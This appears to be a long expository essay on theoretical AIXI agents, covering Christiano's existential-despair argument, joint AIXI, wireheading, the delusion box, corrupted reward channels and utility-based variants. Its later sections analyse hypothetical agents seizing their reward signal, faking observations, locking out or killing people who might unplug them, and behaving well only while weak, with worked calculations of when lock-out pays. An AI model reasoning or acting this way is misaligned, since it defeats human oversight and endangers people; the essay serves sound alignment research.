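Christiano thought A might avoid concluding that its actions do nothing, because no physical computer can do perfect Solomonoff induction. A can't run a full simulation of a world that contains A, so it can never confirm that Model 2 predicts W2 correctly. Model 1 is much easier to check, because it predicts that W2 will carry the bit A has just chosen.

Suppose A has sent 12,000 bits and has had time to check Model 2's prediction for 1,000 of them. If A treats each of the other 11,000 as a coin flip that Model 2 might have got wrong, Model 2 loses a factor of $2^{11{,}000}$. This exceeds its original lead of $2^{10{,}000}$, so Model 1 is ahead by a factor of $2^{1{,}000}$. Model 3 relies on the same unchecked physics and loses the same factor. A would then trust Model 1 and make only the mistakes that people on LessWrong already expected of AIXI.

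Christiano thought good behaviour was fragile if it depended on an AI failing to realise something, and he gave three reasons why A probably would realise it.

A good method of approximate inference should not penalize a model for every calculation the agent lacks time to do. Someone who trusts a calculator does not halve that trust for each sum they leave unchecked. If A were sensible, it would give some fixed probability to the claim that Model 2 is right about every bit on W2. If that probability is 1/1,000, Model 2 loses about 10 bits of its 10,000-bit lead, however many predictions remain unchecked.

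A may also be able to see its own hardware. If a camera shows A the memory cell from which W2 takes its next bit, A can read the bit and predict W2 by ordinary physics, so Model 1's rule about W2 doesn't improve the prediction. Model 1 predicts better only when A sees what W2 carries without seeing what caused it, which may be rare. Christiano added that A might find subtler programs in which its outputs control the world, so a full answer would depend on the details of how A makes inferences and what it can observe.

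Finally, the part of A that does inference may contain the information that an algorithm produces A's outputs, if only as an aid to calculation. That part would then assign some probability to Models 1 and 2 always agreeing. Their continued agreement would raise that probability until A accepted Model 2.

A commenter saw a more basic obstacle, which was that Model 2 would require A to simulate itself endlessly. The commenter concluded that no computable approximation of AIXI would ever consider a world containing a model of itself. Christiano had already answered a similar objection by saying that he couldn't model himself either, but could still learn that human behaviour results from physical law.

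His answer works for an agent that can form beliefs about programs it can't run. An agent that gives weight only to programs it has finished running would give Model 2 none, so it would avoid this kind of despair. AIXItl instead relies on proofs about expected reward under the exact universal prior. That prior gives Model 2 its full weight, but it's hard to say whether any proof short enough for AIXItl to find could establish much about Model 2. The phrase "an approximation of AIXI" is therefore too vague to settle whether Christiano's prediction holds.

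### Do the odd hypotheses cancel?

If Model 3 predicts a reward for outputting a certain string, an equally simple program predicts a loss for the same string. A commenter called these Models 3.1 and 3.2 and argued that they should cancel. Both fit A's experience equally well until A outputs the string, so if they are equally long, they keep equal weights and the predicted gain offsets the predicted loss. All odd programs might pair off like this, in which case A's choice would depend only on Model 1.

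Christiano's post had already compared the problem to Pascal's Wager and called such cancellation possible but "outlandishly unlikely". With his numbers, the cancellation would have to be almost exact. Suppose the exception in Model 3.1 takes 100 bits and the one in Model 3.2 takes 101. Relative to Model 2, their weights are $2^{-100}$ and $2^{-101}$, so cancelling them leaves $2^{-101}$, while Model 1 has a weight of $2^{-10{,}000}$. A one-bit difference between two mirror-image programs therefore outweighs Model 1 by a factor of $2^{9{,}899}$.

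The choice of universal machine, which defines program length, can affect which of the two programs is shorter. In pure prediction this choice matters little, because it changes the error bounds only by a constant. Leike and Hutter knew of no theorem showing the same for AIXI.

Rewards usually have limits, which also upsets the symmetry. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and A ordinarily receives 0.9, a promised gain can be at most 0.1, but a threatened loss can be as large as 0.9. Even if the leftovers from all the pairs averaged out to zero, A would still look for the string with the highest expected reward, probably one where the promise outweighs the threat.

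The cancellation argument works for Model 2, which gives the same reward for every action and so cancels exactly. Cole Wyeth made this point in a later comment on *AIXI and Existential Despair*, where he called Christiano's argument for erratic behaviour weak. He thought an AIXI in complete control of its actions would ignore the possibility that its environment computes them. But programs like Model 3 respond to A's outputs, so Wyeth's point doesn't apply to them.

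### What free actions save

Wyeth also objected to how AIXI measures simplicity. He called the agent's actions "free" because environment programs receive them as input and need no bits to reproduce them. A program that uses the actions does not need to include a physical explanation of where they come from.

This removes one possible argument for Model 2, but not Christiano's main one. Model 1 must include the instructions that connect A's outputs to W2, even if the outputs themselves add no bits to its length. Whether getting the outputs this way saves enough bits to offset the instructions depends on how many bits it would take to describe A.

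Suppose A's model of the world covers only the room around the box. A program that predicts W2 by simulating A's computer has to describe the computer and its software, which might take 50,000 bits. A program that uses the outputs it is given doesn't need that description. It needs only 10,000 bits to describe the connection, so it is 40,000 bits shorter. The shorter program is a version of Model 1, so A doesn't despair.

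In Christiano's universe, the computer develops from the simple laws and initial conditions, as everything else does, so a program that simulates the universe needs no extra bits to specify the computer. Christiano said that similar problems would arise in more realistic settings, where A knows only its surroundings and predicts them imperfectly. The room example suggests that they would arise only if A is easier to describe than its connection to W2.

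In the comments, one reader imagined that A's output wire leads to a repeater, which sends each output back as the start of the next input. The reader argued that "it repeats what I send" is surely a much simpler hypothesis than one that ignores A's outputs and predicts complicated inputs. Christiano replied that a simulation of the universe already contains A, so the right bits appear on W2 without any further assumption. The reader is right if the repeater is all that A ever observes, because a program that copies its input takes very few bits. But if A needs the whole of physics to explain its other observations, then Christiano is right, because that physics also predicts the repeater's signals.

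The other reader asked whether a program could use the free outputs as information, for example to replace part of its description of the initial conditions. Christiano thought not, because a program has to account for A's first $N$ input bits before it can use A's first $N$ output bits, and the outputs contain no information that did not come from the inputs. Strictly, the outputs also depend on how A works, so if A is deterministic, they can save at most about as many bits as it takes to describe A.

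That limit disappears if A is AIXI itself. AIXI can't represent any physics that contains a computer making AIXI's choices. As Wyeth puts it in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), AIXI is too smart for AIXI to understand. AIXI therefore has no Model 2 in Christiano's sense. An exact AIXI might still settle into a routine, such as always pulling the left lever, and a program that ignores the lever and predicts a steady reward would then fit its observations. But that program extrapolates from the routine without computing AIXI's decisions.

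Christiano's argument is therefore about approximations, as he said in his first paragraph. In the comments he said that AIXI works fine in the setting it was meant for. Wyeth allowed that the argument might apply in two cases. In the first, something in the world can corrupt the agent's actions, as in Armstrong's example of the reversal button. If a technician flips a bit in A's processor, W2 carries something other than what A would have chosen. Model 2 can predict the change and Model 1 can't, so a despairing agent and one that merely wants to guard its processor would be learning from the same evidence. In the second case, the agent applies Solomonoff induction directly to its whole history, including its actions. Wyeth knew of no publication that defined such an agent exactly.

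### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter defined this agent in 2025 and named it joint AIXI. They had found no solid proof of the common claim that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent, Wyeth and Hutter explain, and decided to investigate it themselves. Joint AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print one long sequence in which actions and percepts alternate. If $\xi$ is the universal prior over such sequences and $h$ is the history so far, the probability of the next percept $e$ after action $a$ is

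$$\xi(e \mid h\,a) = \frac{\xi(h\,a\,e)}{\xi(h\,a)}.$$

The denominator contains the action, so a program gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions correctly. The agent then plans as AIXI does.

This changes the role of a hypothesis in which actions have no effect. Take two equally probable universes, and suppose the lever is disconnected in both. In the lucky universe the agent pulls left with probability 0.9 and always receives 1. In the unlucky one it pulls left with probability 0.1 and always receives 0. Ordinary AIXI has no reason to prefer either direction. For joint AIXI, pulling left is evidence of living in the lucky universe:

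$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

Pulling left therefore has an expected reward of 0.9 and pulling right only 0.1, so joint AIXI pulls left. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be, as Meulemans and colleagues put it, the best news. Hypotheses like Model 2 now affect which action the agent chooses. An agent convinced that physics determines everything it does would still prefer some actions to others, though perhaps for reasons its designers would dislike.

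### Failing to learn a copying environment

Wyeth and Hutter studied how well joint AIXI learns in the simplest environment they could find, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They started with the worst case, treating the actions as though an adversary had chosen them, because joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to guarantee anything about them.

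The mathematics comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which studied sequences in which every even bit copies the bit before it, while the odd bits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane remark that any child would soon learn to predict the even bits. Whether Solomonoff induction would learn them too had been an open problem for six years. The same question matters for classification, where a learner sees images that may follow no pattern and has to predict labels that do.

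They proved that for some sequences of this kind, the probability Solomonoff induction gives to the copied bit never settles at 1. Such a sequence can't be computable, because Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence.

The proof first constructs a string that is very unlikely to continue under the universal prior. The procedure starts with the empty string and runs more and more programs for longer and longer. As soon as the programs that would continue the string with a particular bit have total weight above $2^{-1{,}000}$, it adds the opposite bit. Every added bit uses up more than $2^{-1{,}000}$ of the available weight, so the procedure must eventually stop adding bits. The programs that print the finished string followed by another bit then have total weight at most $2^{-999}$.

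A short program can carry out this procedure, printing the string as it goes and then searching forever for another bit to print. If the program has 300 bits of instructions and uses 20 bits for the number 1,000, its weight is $2^{-320}$. Given the finished string, the probability of any continuation is therefore at most $2^{-999}/2^{-320} = 2^{-679}$, and nearly all the probability is on the sequence having ended.

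Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings, with larger and larger numbers in place of 1,000, and write every bit twice. A program that gets stuck after a certain bit can be changed slightly so that it gets stuck between that bit and its copy. So at infinitely many of the copied bits, the universal prior gives more than some fixed probability to the sequence ending there.

For joint AIXI, this means some sequence of actions prevents the agent from becoming confident that its reward will copy its action. The probability it gives to the whole series of rewards, given the actions, falls to zero. For ordinary AIXI, that probability has a positive lower bound, which is about $2^{-20}$ if a program that copies its input takes 20 bits. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that joint AIXI's beliefs about environments do not dominate AIXI's, meaning that joint AIXI's probabilities are not always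 at least some fixed fraction of AIXI's. They conjecture that AIXI's beliefs do not dominate joint AIXI's either.

The result resembles Christiano's claim in that predicting actions along with percepts can stop an agent from fully learning what its actions do. But joint AIXI assigns almost all of the probability it withholds from the right reward to the history ending, rather than to a hypothesis like Model 2, in which its actions are irrelevant, or to a jackpot for some odd string. Lattimore and colleagues also note that the probability of the right reward stays above some positive constant. Joint AIXI would be closer to an agent that keeps expecting to die than to one that thinks its actions do nothing, and the theorem does not show that it would act erratically.

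### Removing the missing probability

Solomonoff's normalization removes this failure by sharing out the missing probability. Suppose joint AIXI assigns 0.30 to the right reward, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.69 to the history ending. Normalization divides the first two numbers by their sum, which gives about 0.97 and 0.03. Lattimore and colleagues proved that after normalization, the probability of the copied bit goes to 1, whatever the other bits are. The same holds for any pattern that a program can check and predict.

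This is because the output of a program that breaks the pattern reveals where the break occurs. If a program copies correctly for a long time and then prints one wrong bit, adding a check that halts at the first mistake turns it into a program that stops at that bit. But as a string grows, programs that print exactly that string and halt have a vanishing share of the weight of all programs whose output begins with it, so correct predictions outweigh wrong ones.

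Wyeth and Hutter apply this to environments. If the true environment is computable and deterministic and never stops sending percepts, a normalized joint AIXI learns to predict it under any sequence of actions, even one chosen by an adversary. This result covers the copying environment. The agent learns what follows from the actions it takes, but it doesn't necessarily learn what would have followed from others. In Christiano's box, Models 1 and 2 agree about all the actions A takes, so a theorem of this kind can't be used to distinguish them.

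Nobody has extended the theorem to environments with an element of chance. Lattimore and colleagues listed this as an open problem and expected it to need a different approach, and Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to hold in them. The theorem also does not establish how long learning takes.

### When the agent chooses its own actions

In the negative theorem, an adversary chooses the actions, but a working joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a sequence that confuses it. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

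The usual learning theorems do not settle this question, because joint AIXI may lack a grain of truth, as AIXI does in a world that contains it. Meulemans and colleagues point out that even in an ordinary environment, joint AIXI's actions and percepts may form a sequence that none of its hypotheses describes. Reflective oracles remove this particular difficulty.

Joint AIXI plans on the assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth considers an agent that plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions from experience. This agent can account for damage or radiation that might change how it acts later, but it may also come to expect, without good reason, that it will choose badly.

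In Wyeth's example, an agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island. Once in the water, it could swim across or let itself sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, staying put 5 and drowning 0. The agent jumps in if it trusts itself to swim. But if it gives itself only a 40% chance of swimming, it expects 4 from jumping, so it stays on shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

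This agent knows that its present action has an effect and is uncertain only about what it will do next. Like the despair of Christiano's agent, this uncertainty lasts because the evidence that would remove it concerns actions the agent doesn't take. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with nearly complete trust in itself would act almost optimally in a deterministic environment. He later marked the theorem as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't normally take, and he said he doubted the theorem was true as stated.

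## Seizing the reward signal: wireheading and the delusion box

The wireheading objection concerns an agent that can act on the source of its reward, whereas Christiano's agent came to doubt that its actions had any effect. An artificial agent wireheads if it takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what its designers wanted to encourage. Rats did something similar in the 1950s, when Olds and Milner let them press a lever that sent current to the reward circuits in their brains.

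### Why a reward maximizer prefers the wire

AIXI's formula adds up the rewards $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ that arrive in its percepts, regardless of how they got there. Suppose a person sends a robot a reward of 0.6 per cycle for sorting parcels, and the robot has ten cycles left. Sorting until the end would earn it 6. It could instead spend one cycle connecting its reward wire to a battery, earning nothing in that cycle and the maximum of 1 in each of the other nine. That totals 9, so the robot connects the battery.

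The robot doesn't have to be sure this will work. If the battery has no effect, it goes back to sorting, having lost one cycle, and ends with 5.4. If $p$ is the probability of success, the expected reward from trying is $9p + 5.4(1-p)$, which exceeds 6 whenever $p$ is above 1/6. With only two cycles left, the robot would keep sorting, because sorting would earn 1.2 and the battery at most 1.

In a 2012 argument on LessWrong, one commenter objected that an optimizer has no reason to swap its goal for an easier one. A program searching for a proof of a theorem, for example, can't choose to prove a simpler theorem instead. Another commenter answered that the goal stays the same and only the input changes. A robot rewarded for camera images of a happy puppy can follow a puppy around, but it scores higher by the original standard if it prints a photograph of one and tapes it over the lens.

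The objector also complained that Hutter's formalism contains no action for changing the input wires, but it doesn't need one. An environment program can simulate a world in which ordinary movements bring the robot's arm to the wire and the percepts then change. The tampering happens in the environment, so a Cartesian agent can foresee it.

### Who claimed what, 2002–2012

Wei Dai later recalled putting the argument to Hutter in 2002 and getting no reply. It appeared on the SL4 list in January 2005, in Yudkowsky's (2005) *Technical definitions of FAI* (Friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably acts in people's interests). Yudkowsky was looking for a property that one could prove a self-improving AI would always keep, and he used AIXI to show how such a proof could succeed and still be useless. Suppose someone proved that a self-improving AIXI would always maximize its "reward channel". The theorem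 would still be true if the AI made that phrase refer to an internal counter that it could easily increase, instead of to the big green button its users press.

Yudkowsky then considered an AIXI that worked exactly as Hutter had specified. He thought it would "rewrite its future light cone", meaning everything it could ever affect, to make its reward as likely as possible to stay at the maximum, and would give no weight to human lives. This prediction is much stronger than the claim that AIXI would seize its reward, since an agent could do that and leave the rest of the world alone.

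Hutter knew of the problem too. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he had written that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the humans who reward them. He called this a general sociological problem, not one specific to AIXI. In his 2005 book he added that AIXI might hack its reward directly if there were no humans to manipulate. But he thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term, and most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* acknowledges Hutter's discussion and proposes a remedy.

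The comparison with drugs is weak. Drug users damage their health and judgement, which reduces their later rewards, whereas the robot with the battery gives up one cycle and can still see and plan as well as before. A long lifetime gives it more reason to connect the battery, provided it can stay safe afterwards.

Hutter still treated the matter as unsettled. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at that year's Singularity Summit he presented a formal framework that seemed intended to answer questions such as whether an advanced intelligence would like drugs or suicide. In a 2010 talk he said he could prove in some cases, but not all, that wireheading would not happen. Some people on LessWrong were more confident. Roko, a regular contributor, said in a presentation that AIXI gets rid of all the humans, then "gets a brick, and puts it on the reward button".

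Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued that the Singularity Institute neglected AI that only displays plans for people to consider. Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that such an AI would still need specialists who could read Hutter's equations and see that AIXI would try to gain control of its reward channel. He added that Hutter had realised, after talking to people at the Institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize the reward button.

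A reader asked Hutter, who wrote back: "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky replied that Hutter tended to talk himself out of such conclusions, but acknowledged that his memory might be wrong. He clearly remembered Hutter responding to the problem with an equation for a very short-sighted AIXI, which would stay in its box pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. Carl Shulman, then at the Institute, remembered overhearing a similar conversation, but with Schmidhuber.

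The disputed sentence combines two claims, that AIXI would seize its reward and that it would kill its users. Hutter acknowledges in his own book that the first is possible. The second is a further prediction, and Shulman agreed that nobody had proved what an AIXI embedded in the real world would do.

### The delusion box

AlexMennen (2013), in a LessWrong wiki entry, describes Yudkowsky's argument as similar to the one Ring and Orseau made with their delusion box. The box stands for any means by which an agent can alter its own inputs. They divide the world into an inner environment and the box, and divide each action into two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$. The inner environment responds to $a^e_t$ with an observation $o^e_t$. The other part, $d_t$, is a program that the box runs on this observation before the agent receives it:

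$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask what four agents would do with it once the agents had explored enough to assign a high probability to its existence. The agents all plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they value and how far ahead they look.

The reinforcement-learning agent values the reward in its latest observation, as AIXI does, so it programs the box to replace that number with 1. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would earn without using the box. If full reward over the whole horizon counts as 1, using the box is worth more than $P$. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

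$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For an ordinary reward of 0.6, this bound gives a probability of about 0.71. The parcel robot needed a probability of only 1/6 because a failed attempt lost it only one cycle, while the bound allows for much greater losses.

The goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by its observations, which it can reach only once. Each step of delay halves the goal's value. Suppose the goal is a camera image of a finished bridge, which takes 20 steps to build and 3 steps to fake. The real bridge is worth $2^{-20}$ and the fake is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$, where $P$ is the probability the agent gives the box, so the agent fakes the image if $P$ is above $2^{-17}$, or about 1 in 131,000. Replacing the reward with a goal does not help if the agent checks the goal only through its own observations.

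The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A predictor makes roughly $n$ errors while learning an environment that starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$. The environments that contain a box have more total weight than the true environment alone, so the agent can learn that it has a box long before it understands the rest of the world. For example, it might make 50 errors while learning about the box and 500 while learning everything else. Once it believes the box exists, it programs the box to show it a predictable sequence and avoids the remaining errors, much as Soares's predictor does by covering its own camera.

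The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that still fit the history $h$, measured a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose two environments remain, each with a weight of 1/4, and a door is red in one and blue in the other. If the agent programs the box to show zeros, both environments predict zeros, and $\rho(h)$ stays at 1/2. The agent looks at the door instead, because doing so rules out one environment and lowers $\rho(h)$ to 1/4.

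Orseau explained the difference to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. An agent cannot create new knowledge for itself by manipulating the environment, because it already knows whatever it would put there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property. Knowledge-seeking also removes the usual conflict between exploring and collecting reward, since exploring is the agent's only goal.

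Orseau said in the same interview that the 2011 agent works properly only in deterministic environments. Elsewhere, it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television for ever. He was then finishing a paper with Lattimore and Hutter on a version for all computable environments that include chance. He expected the new agent to leave a source of information from time to time and explore elsewhere.

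Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but they show only that such an agent is hard to delude. Its utility function includes nothing about people's welfare, so it could destroy a laboratory with people inside if doing so ruled out more possible environments than leaving the laboratory alone.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

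An agent that cannot be harmed risks nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau therefore also ask what the four agents would do if the environment could rewrite their code. They compare the four with their survival agent, which gets 1 at each step where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

They find that the reinforcement-learning agent now behaves like the survival agent. Their argument covers a simple case in which the environment can change the agent's code only by replacing it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. With its original code, the best possible agent sets its reward to 1 in every step. As a simpleton, it receives 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is running, so the two agents maximize the same quantity. In this case the box changes only the reward, so the agent can still watch the world for threats.

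| Agent | What it values | With the box | If the environment can also rewrite its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward in its latest observation | Sets the reward to 1 | Acts like a survival agent |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal | Fakes them | Uses the box from a safe place, or pursues the goal in the world |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Shows itself a predictable sequence | Acts much like a survival agent, but the box blinds it |
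| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out environments | Does not use it consistently | Protects its code so that it can go on learning |

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because deluding themselves means replacing their observations, which leaves them unable to see danger coming. A goal-seeker might make itself safe before it uses the box, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating with the environment as ways to do so. The knowledge-seeker must also survive, but survival isn't enough for it because it could survive without learning anything.

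Few of these results are theorems. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs where they can. The inequalities for the reinforcement-learning and goal-seeking agents come closest to proofs, but they assume that the agent already believes in the box. The argument about prediction relies on an approximate count of errors. The results for the knowledge-seeker and the equivalence with the survival agent concern ideal agents that know their true environment from the start. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to behave similarly in the long run, but they don't prove it.

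### Would a reward-seizer be inert or dangerous?

Between 2012 and 2014, people on LessWrong who agreed that AIXI would seize its reward disagreed about what it would do next. One commenter listed three possibilities: it might only press its button, fly away in a spaceship to press it undisturbed on solar power, or kill all humans so that nobody could ever switch it off. The commenter expected the first, because every plan that includes pressing the button brings the same maximum reward, so AIXI would have no reason to prefer a more elaborate one. It would also fail to see that pulling its power cord would end its rewards, and would eventually run out of electricity, though it might do a lot of damage first.

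Another participant imagined an asteroid that would destroy the machine in 2036. AIXI would lose reward if it ignored the asteroid, so it would stop pressing its button to build an interceptor, hijacking factories if necessary. It would have the same reason to deal with a human who planned to unplug it. Orseau also took the more worrying view in a comment on his interview, writing that once people could no longer threaten the agent or force it to obey, it would pursue its utility and consider them only as tools.

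The plans tie only if the reward is equally safe under all of them. Suppose the parcel robot has connected its battery and receives a reward of 1 per cycle. After each cycle, there is a 1% chance that someone disconnects the battery for good. The robot can prevent this by spending one cycle, with no reward, locking everyone out.

| Cycles left | Expected reward from sitting still | Reward from locking people out |
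|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.56 | 9 |
| 15 | 13.99 | 14 |
| 100 | 63.40 | 99 |

The robot locks people out unless its lifetime is fourteen cycles or fewer, in which case it sits still. If its lifetime is infinite but each cycle counts for a fraction γ of the one before, it locks them out when γ is above 10/11. This is why a very short-sighted AIXI, like the one Yudkowsky remembered Hutter proposing, might stay in its box.

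However, short-sightedness protects people only while they are not an immediate threat. If a technician is already reaching for the battery, and the robot has a 50% chance of losing it after each cycle, then with only five cycles left the robot's expected reward is 1.94 if it sits still and 4 if it locks the technician out. If it can press the button with one arm and bolt the door with the other, it gives up no reward by locking the door, so any risk of losing the battery is enough reason to do it. Because the formula has no penalty for hurting people, AIXI would persuade, imprison or kill them, whichever best protected the reward.

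The calculation holds only if the robot can represent the loss it is guarding against. A disconnected battery is easy to represent, because percepts keep arriving with a reward of 0. Orseau pointed out to Muehlhauser that damage to the sensors and motors is almost as easy to represent. He thought the traditional framework was fairly safe to use as long as one could treat the brain as unbreakable and immune to drugs, heat and ageing.

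AIXI has more difficulty with threats to its processor. In Dai's program E, the connecting code keeps sending AIXI's actions to the motors whatever happens to the processor, so an AIXI that relies on E will guard its button and reward wire but leave its processor exposed. If the processor's power cord also supplies the camera and reward wire, AIXI can foresee that pulling it would stop the percepts, but if the cord supplies only the processor, E predicts no loss. Ring and Orseau's survival result does not settle whether AIXI would protect its processor, because their modifiable agents do two things that AIXI does not: they receive their own code back from the environment, and they plan with the code they expect to have.

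Yudkowsky believed both that AIXI would drop an anvil on its head and that it would remake the world to secure its reward. These predictions are consistent if AIXI protects its reward signal but overlooks its processor, although an agent that careless about its hardware would not protect its reward for long. Such a machine could remove everyone who might stop pressing the reward button and then destroy itself by accident. The participants had no way to calculate whether it would last long enough to do much harm.

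Some people doubted that a realistic learner would try to seize the reward signal. One commenter described a game-playing AI that an operator rewards for good moves. The AI models the game and the operator's judgement, and chooses moves that score well under both models. It isn't clever enough to model the operator well as a person with a button, so it never thinks of seizing the button. A limited learner may well behave this way. AIXI's hypotheses, however, include programs that simulate the operator, the button and the wire, and AIXI will rely on those programs if they predict best.

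Good behaviour in training is also poor evidence about which of these an agent has learned. Another commenter predicted that a well-made AI would ask for clarification and permission before doing anything people might dislike. A critic replied that an AIXI-like agent would do the same while it was young, because asking would be its only way to avoid being told "Bad AI!", but that once it was powerful enough, it could stop people from typing those words.

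### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats wireheading as one case of the more general problem of whether an agent that receives only a reward signal can learn when that signal is wrong. Its other examples include a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor, and a real agent trained on a boat-racing game, which kept circling a small lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race.

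They start from a Markov decision process in which each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which reflects what the designers want. A corruption function $C$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

$C$ leaves the reward unchanged in an uncorrupted state, but in the shower it gives 1 whatever the true reward is. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is how much true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the world from the beginning.

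"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can guarantee less than half of the worst possible regret, the reward lost by not acting optimally. For example, suppose a robot in a two-room house observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Both readings may be right, or both may be corrupted and the true rewards reversed. The robot sees the same thing in either case. If it spends 30 of its 100 steps in the shower, it loses 70 in the first case and 30 in the second. Its best guarantee is to spend 50 steps in each room and lose 50 in either case, which is half of the worst possible loss of 100.

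Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the observed reward can be unrelated to the true one. They then make the problem much easier by assuming that only a limited number of states may be corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have a high true reward. For example, at least half of the states that might be corrupt must have a true reward above 1/2. Under these conditions, they compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that tries to maximize true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence.

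Both can still fail almost completely. In some classes of worlds that meet the conditions, each agent's average regret per step approaches $1 - 1/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With eight states that is 0.875, when the most an agent could lose is 1. The first agent goes to whichever state shows the highest reward. The other works out which observed reward is the best sign of a high true reward, and then settles in a state that shows this number, but in the worst case that state is corrupt. Good intentions don't help an agent that has no data about which readings to trust. (The theorem requires that, after the agent has visited every state, its beliefs favour one state over all others in at least one of the worlds.)

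This result matters for the older argument because it separates two faults that writers about AIXI tended to treat as one. AIXI maximizes the signal, so it would stay in the shower even if it knew the water had broken the sensor. The second agent would leave if it knew the sensor was broken, but it may have no way of finding out.

Everitt and colleagues say this ignorance arises because an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it gets no evidence against a corrupt state that appears excellent. They suggest letting the agent learn about states without having to be in them. A person in the lab could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless, or the robot could learn this from stories about how people live. Such feedback can sometimes remove the problem completely if systematic sensor errors cause the corruption.

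They also suggest making the agent optimize less. It chooses at random among states whose observed reward is high enough, instead of going to the state with the highest. If 100 states qualify and 2 of them are corrupt, it has a 98% chance of choosing an uncorrupted one. This helps only if uncorrupted states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and an agent that can build its own delusion box might produce any number of corrupt states.

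Hutter returned to the subject in 2022, when he, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne argued that sufficiently advanced agents would interfere with the provision of their reward. Suppose a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the camera reads. The agent can test this by holding a paper with a higher number in front of the camera. Its reward then rises, as only the second hypothesis predicts.

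They assume that the agent does not begin with a strong bias towards the first hypothesis and that it loses little by running the test. To conclude that the outcome would be dangerous, they also assume that the agent could defeat people who tried to stop it. These assumptions are judgements about what agents are likely to be like, so the conclusion is a prediction, not a theorem about AIXI.

BoMAI is a modified AIXI with a short horizon. Its designers assumed that AIXI itself would eventually hijack its reward. BoMAI maximizes only its reward in the current episode, which it spends sealed in a room with a human operator. Opening the door ends the episode, so power over the outside world is useful to BoMAI only if it can gain and benefit from that power before the episode ends. Its designers proved, under assumptions about what it can learn, that it eventually stops seeking such power. It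 could still manipulate the operator in the room to get a higher reward.

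## Giving AIXI a utility function over the world

BoMAI's designers kept the reward and limited what the agent could gain by seizing it. Other researchers replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, but kept its universal prior and planning. They tried to make the utility depend on the state of the world instead of on the agent's percepts.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, circulated in 2011 and published in 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a two-step way to give an agent a utility function over the world. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model. Hibbard used two small examples to argue that such an agent would not delude itself. If its model correctly represents a blocked camera, blocking the camera does not improve anything in the modelled world.

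Anja Heinisch, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, made a smaller change in *Universal agents and utility functions* (November 2012). She replaced the sum of rewards in AIXI's formula with a utility function over the whole history of actions and observations. She thought this was safer than a reward but strictly harder to build, because the designers have to describe what they value before they turn the agent on.

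### The modified choice rule

The following month Alex Mennen (2012), in *A Utility-Maximizing Variant of AIXI*, objected that a function of the history still depends only on what the agent sees and does. Designers could assign low utility to actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any gap in their list. Mennen therefore made utility depend on the environment program:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1\ldots o_m}u(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

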